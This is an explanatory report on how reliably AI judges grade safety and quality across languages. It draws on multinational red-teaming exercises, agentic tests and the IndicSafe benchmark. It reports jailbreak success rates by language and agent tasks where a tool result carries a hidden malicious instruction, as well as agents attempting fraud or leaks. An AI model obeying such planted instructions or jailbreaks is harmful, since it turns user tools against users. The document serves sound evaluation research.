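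It would help to have both groups grade the same parallel items, ideally with some bilingual raters grading both versions. If the groups' averages differ on items whose two versions the bilingual raters consider equal, the groups are probably using the scale differently. Having a second rater grade part of each language's sample also shows how much individual raters disagree.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* recommends recording raters' language competence, their subject knowledge, and the population they represent. It notes that unfamiliarity with a text's dialect can cause disagreement. For example, a speaker of Egyptian Arabic may misjudge a response written in Moroccan Arabic.

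### Using one system's correction for another

Labelling every system's responses in every language is expensive. Five systems in four languages need 4,000 labels if each system gets 200 per language. An evaluator might therefore measure the judge's error rates on one system and apply them to the others.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting a judge's scores with shared error rates can increase the error. On biology questions from the exam MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B, but raw scores from Mistral Large as the judge put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3 points that made the wrong ranking look reliable.

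The judge was much less informative about Gemma's answers than about Qwen's. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Tuned prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, which was too high.

Checking that the error rates look similar isn't enough either. On maths questions, the error rates didn't differ detectably between the two models, and Gemma's true lead was 0.3 points. But the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. A shared correction is therefore a poor basis for ranking systems that are close together.

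The same problem can arise across languages if one system writes natural Swahili and another writes Swahili that sounds translated. In Yeom and colleagues' test, M-Prometheus graded free-text answers from its own base model, Qwen2.5 14B, more harshly than those from any other model. Lee and colleagues suggest that when response length or style affects the judge, evaluators measure error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, then combine the corrected results. An evaluator who can't afford labels for every system should at least get them for the systems whose ranking matters.

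### What a report should state

Fiedler and *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* both provide reporting checklists. For an evaluation in several languages, the report should state:

- the language of the rubric, reference answers and responses
- the raw and corrected results for each language, with the correction formula
- the number of human labels per language and system, and how the evaluator chose the responses to label
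- the judge's sensitivity and specificity in each language, or the average difference between human and judge scores, with intervals
- which sources of uncertainty the final intervals include
- who the raters were, how well they agreed, and whether the language groups graded any shared items
- any error rates or offsets taken from another language or system.

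## Comparing safety across languages

When a model scores as less safe in Farsi than in English, the result depends on both the model's behaviour and how the AI judge rates it. In a joint exercise by eight countries and the EU, a judge disagreed with human annotators on up to 19% of responses, depending on the language. The largest safety gap the annotators found between English and another language was about 10 to 15 percentage points.

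A judge's scores can hide a real difference between a model's answers in two languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about how to deal with a neighbour who makes unlicensed firearms. In English, the model advised avoiding contact and reporting the neighbour. In Farsi, it advised talking to the neighbour directly. The judge accepted both answers.

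A judge can also report a difference in safety between languages when the answers have the same content. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), a model predicted a loan applicant's credit score in one line, with no warning about the limits of such a prediction. The judge rated the English answer safe and its Hindi translation unsafe.

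### The multilingual joint exercise

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ran the exercise in the months up to February 2025 and published its report in June 2025. A version appeared on a research archive in January 2026. The exercise tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English and nine other languages. The full set had 699 prompts per language on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to make a model ignore its instructions). The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts.

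A third model, not named in the report, judged whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Native or fluent speakers then did the same.

| Language | Responses on which judge and humans disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |

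These rates aren't fully comparable because the institutes didn't test jailbreaking in Cantonese or Farsi. Jailbreaking caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where it was tested.

It is also unclear whether the rates include disagreements about refusal. The French team reports that the judge and humans agreed on acceptability 97% of the time, which would mean 3% disagreement, not 8.3%. On two of the three datasets, the judge and humans disagreed about refusals in 8% of cases.

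According to the human labels, one model gave acceptable responses 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Both stayed within about 10 to 15 points of their English results in every language. In French, the average gap was about 1 point. In Farsi, 21 of 496 cases, or 4%, had an acceptable English response and an unacceptable Farsi one.

The disagreement with the judge was therefore about as large as the gap to English, and larger in French and Farsi. The judge's safety rates could be off by less than that, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The Japanese team published enough detail to check this for 400 prompts.

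| Japanese responses | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to humans | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, also unacceptable to the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable to humans but not to the judge | 0 | 0 |
| Acceptability rate, humans | 79.8% | 92.5% |
| Acceptability rate, judge | 89.8% | 97.3% |

Every error the judge made was to rate an unacceptable response as acceptable. It missed about half of Model 1's unacceptable responses and almost two thirds of Model 2's, which raised their acceptability rates by 10 and 5 points, respectively. If the judge had made no mistakes in English, its errors on Model 1 would be enough to hide most of a 10-point safety gap between languages.

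It is suspicious, though, that the Japanese annotators found no false alarms in 800 responses. They could see the judge's verdicts and which model had written each response. They may have accepted some of the judge's rejections without much thought, so its true error rate could be higher.

Some differences between languages are too large to dismiss. Jailbreaking prompts succeeded against Model 1 in 63.7% of cases in Japanese and 26.3% in English. The Korean team found 127 jailbreaking cases in which the model's response itself differed between Korean and English. The attack succeeded only in Korean in 98 of these and only in English in 29. Another 19 differences came from how evaluators applied the criteria. Across all languages, Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English labels and those in other languages to the content of the responses.

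### Four kinds of response that judges misread

**Indirect refusals.** The models often avoided flat refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, which the report attributes to politeness norms. A Farsi response, for example, might explain the problem first and decline halfway through. The judge usually missed refusals that didn't come at the start. In the Japanese test above, it missed 159 (42%) of the 376 responses that humans had labelled as refusals.

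Those 159 responses still counted as acceptable, so the mistake didn't affect the safety rate. But it would affect a comparison of refusal rates, and could make a cautious model look more willing to help in Japanese than in English. Politeness can't explain every error, since the judge also missed a Kiswahili response that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"). Overall, though, the Kenyan team found that the judge counted more responses as refusals than people did.

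The judge and the human annotator most commonly disagreed when a response gave a warning but still helped. For example, one user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named person's hair. The response explained what the test would need and recommended consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted it because of the warning, but the human annotator rejected it because it enabled the test.

The judge made the same mistake in English, particularly on privacy questions. Even a judge that is equally lenient in every language can distort a comparison if the model gives more of the responses it is lenient toward in some languages than in others. The report documents such responses in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, among other languages.

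An incoherent or irrelevant response can pass a safety test because it gives no harmful help. The Canadian team notes that many Telugu responses counted as harmless because they had nothing to do with the question. In one French test, the model was supposed to avoid a topic hidden in a coded question. It passed because it decoded the question wrongly and never reached the topic.

How an evaluator counts such responses can decide which language looks safer. Suppose a model gives these responses to 100 prompts in each language:

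| | English | Telugu |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent and acceptable | 85 | 60 |
| Harmful | 13 | 10 |
| Incoherent | 2 | 30 |
| Safety rate if incoherent counts as safe | 87% | 90% |
| Safety rate if incoherent is left out | 87% | 86% |
| Safety rate if incoherent counts as a failure | 85% | 60% |

The model looks safer in Telugu by the first method and much less safe by the last. The network added a "not applicable" label during the exercise, but this kind of label also has to distinguish incoherent text from other problems, such as a cut-off response.

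Models sometimes respond in a different language from the prompt. One model answered Cantonese prompts entirely in English half of the time and entirely in Mandarin 42% of the time, so its "Cantonese" safety rate is based almost entirely on English and Mandarin text. More than 75% of one model's responses to Telugu prompts were in English. If a judge is more accurate in English than in Telugu, its error rate on that test will be lower than it would be on responses written in Telugu.

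### Agents and translated judge prompts

The network's next exercise tested AI agents with tools such as email and file search. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report results in nine languages for 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. The tasks were of three types:

- malicious requests
- ordinary requests in which a tool returned a hidden malicious instruction
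- ordinary requests that an agent could handle unsafely, such as posting a file that contains a password.

Two models served as judges, a large closed one (judge C) and a smaller open one (judge D) whose developer claims it supports only English. The network machine-translated the judges' prompts into the language of each task to see how this would affect their reasoning. But the report doesn't compare translated prompts with English ones on the same agent runs, so it can't show how translation affected the verdicts.

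Translating the prompt doesn't determine which language the judge reasons in. With Farsi prompts, judge C explained its verdicts in Farsi and judge D in English. With Hindi prompts, both usually used English.

The judges disagreed with people more than in the earlier exercise: 15% to 36% of the time for judge C, depending on the language, and 23% to 41% for judge D. The tasks and models were different, and this time the network kept the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. The national teams give these rates:

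| Language | Fraud, judge C | Fraud, judge D | Leaks, judge C | Leaks, judge D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12% | 16% | 20% | 34% |
| French | 10% | 14% | 20% | 34% |
| Korean | 9% | 16% | 25% | 28% |
| Hindi | 27% | 44% | 25% | 52% |
| Kiswahili | 30% | 38% | 45% | 45% |
| Mandarin | 34% | 45% | 52% | 65% |

The Hindi and Mandarin rates are higher than the overall ranges allow. This may be because some teams counted responses that humans marked "not applicable", which the overall figures exclude. Even so, the judges did about as well in French and Korean as in English, and much worse in Hindi and Kiswahili.

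The judges were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Mandarin, so a comparison based on their verdicts would overstate how dangerous the agents are in Mandarin compared with the other languages.

The Japanese team's results show how this can affect a comparison. The table gives the English pass rate minus the Japanese pass rate, in percentage points, as graded by people and by one of the AI judges.

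| Task type | Agent | Humans | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious request | 1 | +5 | +8 |
| Malicious request | 2 | +6 | +19 |
| Hidden malicious instruction | 1 | +8 | −3 |
| Hidden malicious instruction | 2 | −5 | +3 |
| Ordinary request with a risk | 1 | −4 | −15 |
| Ordinary request with a risk | 2 | −7 | +24 |

The judge reversed the direction of the gap in three of the six rows. In the last row, people found agent 2 slightly safer in Japanese, while the judge found it far safer in English. An evaluator who relied on the judge would have been wrong about which language was safer. However, that row covers only 25 tasks per language, so a 24-point gap amounts to six tasks.

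The Canadian team measured the judges' sensitivity to language more directly in Farsi, by counting cases where people gave the English and Farsi runs of a task the same verdict but the judge did not. These made up 5% of cases for judge C and 15% for judge D. By human labels, the agents' pass rates were 10 and 4 points lower in Farsi than in English.

Failed tool calls further complicate the comparison. The Farsi agents often started a harmful task but couldn't finish it, and the Canadian team expects them to become less safe in Farsi as their skills improve. The problem is reversed for ordinary requests, because an agent that fails for technical reasons also fails the safety test.

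A gap between English and Korean looks more likely to be real. People labelled 239 matching pairs of runs. Only the English run passed in 50 pairs, and only the Korean run passed in 9, a 17-point difference in pass rates. The Korean team noticed that agents tended to carry out Korean requests directly but asked for confirmation more often in English, which would explain a real difference in safety.

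### The French and Korean variations

France changed the judge's prompt. The original prompt required the judge to identify the type of task before grading the agent, even though the evaluators already knew it. A mistake can reverse the verdict, because refusing a malicious request counts as a pass but refusing an ordinary one counts as a failure. In one case, the judges mistook a request to move money out of stolen accounts for a harmless one.

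The French version left out this step and added a question about failed tool calls. France ran this version on a different agent as a proof of concept, but the report doesn't say whether the verdicts became more accurate.

The Korean team did five runs at each agent temperature from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, and pass rates didn't change significantly under either judge. In the team's tests, larger agents were usually safer. In one model family, the larger version did worse on fraud, which the team suspects may be partly because the judge mislabelled results. Neither country's team tested whether the language of the judge's prompt affects scores.

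### Judges agree on refusals but not on safety

Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested how agreement depends on what a judge looks for. In English, GPT-4o-mini answered 56 questions about violence, crime and similar harms, and 300 asking for regulated advice or automated decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. The team machine-translated the questions and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. Six judges, prompted in English, then gave yes-or-no verdicts on six criteria.

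The next table shows agreement among the judges on the violence and crime items, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa.

| Criterion | English | Arabic | Hindi | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Helpful | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Safe | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Gives enough warnings | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Explains its answer | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
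| Culturally sensitive | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Judges agreed well on refusals because these usually have explicit signals in the text. They hardly agreed on cultural sensitivity. A manual check of one judge showed that it sometimes based its scores on any mention of the local culture and sometimes on the absence of stereotypes. Agreement on safety was lower in Hindi and Telugu than in English.

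The high agreement on refusals seems to conflict with the Japanese result, where a judge missed 42% of refusals. Agreement was probably high because the refusals were translated from English and kept the direct English form. A model answering in Farsi or Japanese may decline less directly, so a test based on translated refusals can make a judge look more reliable than it will be on a model's own responses.

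On the advice questions, alpha for safety was slightly below zero in every language, although pairs of judges agreed 74% to 79% of the time. Most judges called nearly everything safe, while Claude Haiku 4.5 called most answers unsafe because they gave advice in regulated fields. The judge prompt listed such advice as an example of unsafe content, so Haiku was arguably the one following the rubric, though a majority vote would have overruled it.

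Consistency across languages can be just as misleading. GPT-4o-mini's safety verdicts on the advice items were the same in all six languages because it called every item safe. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which judges were right.

### IndicSafe

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) provide human labels on a larger scale in *IndicSafe*. They wrote 500 prompts about subjects such as caste, religion, politics and health, and native speakers translated them into 12 South Asian languages. Ten models produced 60,000 responses. GPT-4o labelled each response as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous, and bilingual annotators checked 3,000 of them.

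The judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the annotators at a kappa of about 0.64, close to the 0.67 between annotators. This suggests that it was, on average, nearly as reliable as another person. The benchmark's main finding is still hard to interpret. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report that only 12.8% of prompts got the same label in all 12 languages and conclude that the models' safety doesn't carry over between languages.

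Errors by the judge could produce a figure as low as 12.8%. With the published mix of labels, a kappa of 0.64 corresponds to about 76% raw agreement. If a model behaved identically in all 12 languages and the judge's label was right 76% of the time, independently in each, all 12 labels would be right for only about 4% of prompts (0.76¹²). The judge's errors are probably related across languages, which would raise this figure, but the 12.8% still can't be taken as a measure of the models alone.

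The labels also overlap, because "refusal" is a separate label but the annotators' definition of "safe" includes a clear and appropriate refusal. A model that declines a prompt in both Hindi and Odia could get a different label in each language, and the benchmark would count this as a change in safety.

Some "ambiguous" labels may come from the length limit. Responses were limited to 200 tokens, and models often need more tokens to write the same content in South Asian scripts than in English. Responses in some languages may therefore have been cut off, and the guidelines tell annotators to label incomplete responses as ambiguous. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri checked that two standard tokenisers recognised all the scripts, but this doesn't rule out truncation.

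The large differences between models are more convincing. GPT-4o labelled 49.5% of Qwen 1.5's responses unsafe and 1.0% of Grok-3's, a gap far too wide for ordinary judge errors to explain.

### Controls for a safety comparison

The labels should separate harm, refusal and incoherence, so that a polite refusal isn't mistaken for compliance and gibberish isn't counted as a safe response. The evaluator should also record the language of each response and report responses in the wrong language separately. For agents, technical failures need their own label, and the judge's prompt should state the type of task.

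Every language needs to be tested on the same mix of harm categories. An overall rate that includes jailbreaking in Japanese but not in Cantonese can't be used to compare the two. Rates for each category are more useful, since a small average gap can hide large gaps in individual categories. In French, for example, the models were 6 to 8 points safer than in English on one set of privacy questions and 8 to 10 points less safe on jailbreaking.

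Human reviewers should see the borderline cases: responses that combine a warning with help, refusals without a direct no, and any response on which two judges disagree. They should also see a random sample of the responses that the judge accepted without difficulty. In the Japanese test, the judge accepted 359 responses from Model 1, but people found 40 of them unacceptable. Reviewing only the rejected responses would have missed all 40. The random sample also provides the error rates needed to correct each language's results. If the judge gives numerical safety scores, the evaluator should also check that a shared cutoff doesn't accept more responses in one language than in another.

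The reviewers also need a common standard. In one case, the French annotator considered a response detailed enough to be harmful, while the English annotator accepted one with similar content. The Cantonese annotator thought the guidelines allowed harmful details if they came with a warning, but other annotators rejected such responses. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw a response again. It would help to agree on rules for these cases in advance, hide the judge's verdict from reviewers, and have bilingual reviewers label some responses in both languages.

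A safety classifier can't easily replace this work. The Canadian team suggests using one as an extra filter, having found that a small model, Granite Guardian, flagged 96.5% of the Farsi and Telugu prompts about sensitive information as harmful. But only 29 of the 79 tasks in that category came from a malicious user, so the classifier must have flagged nearly all the ordinary requests too.

Vij and colleagues recommend testing judges with different models, wordings and prompt languages. The joint exercises have already collected human labels for responses in up to ten languages. Researchers could rerun the judges on those responses with English and translated prompts to see, with little extra work, how translating the prompt affects scores.
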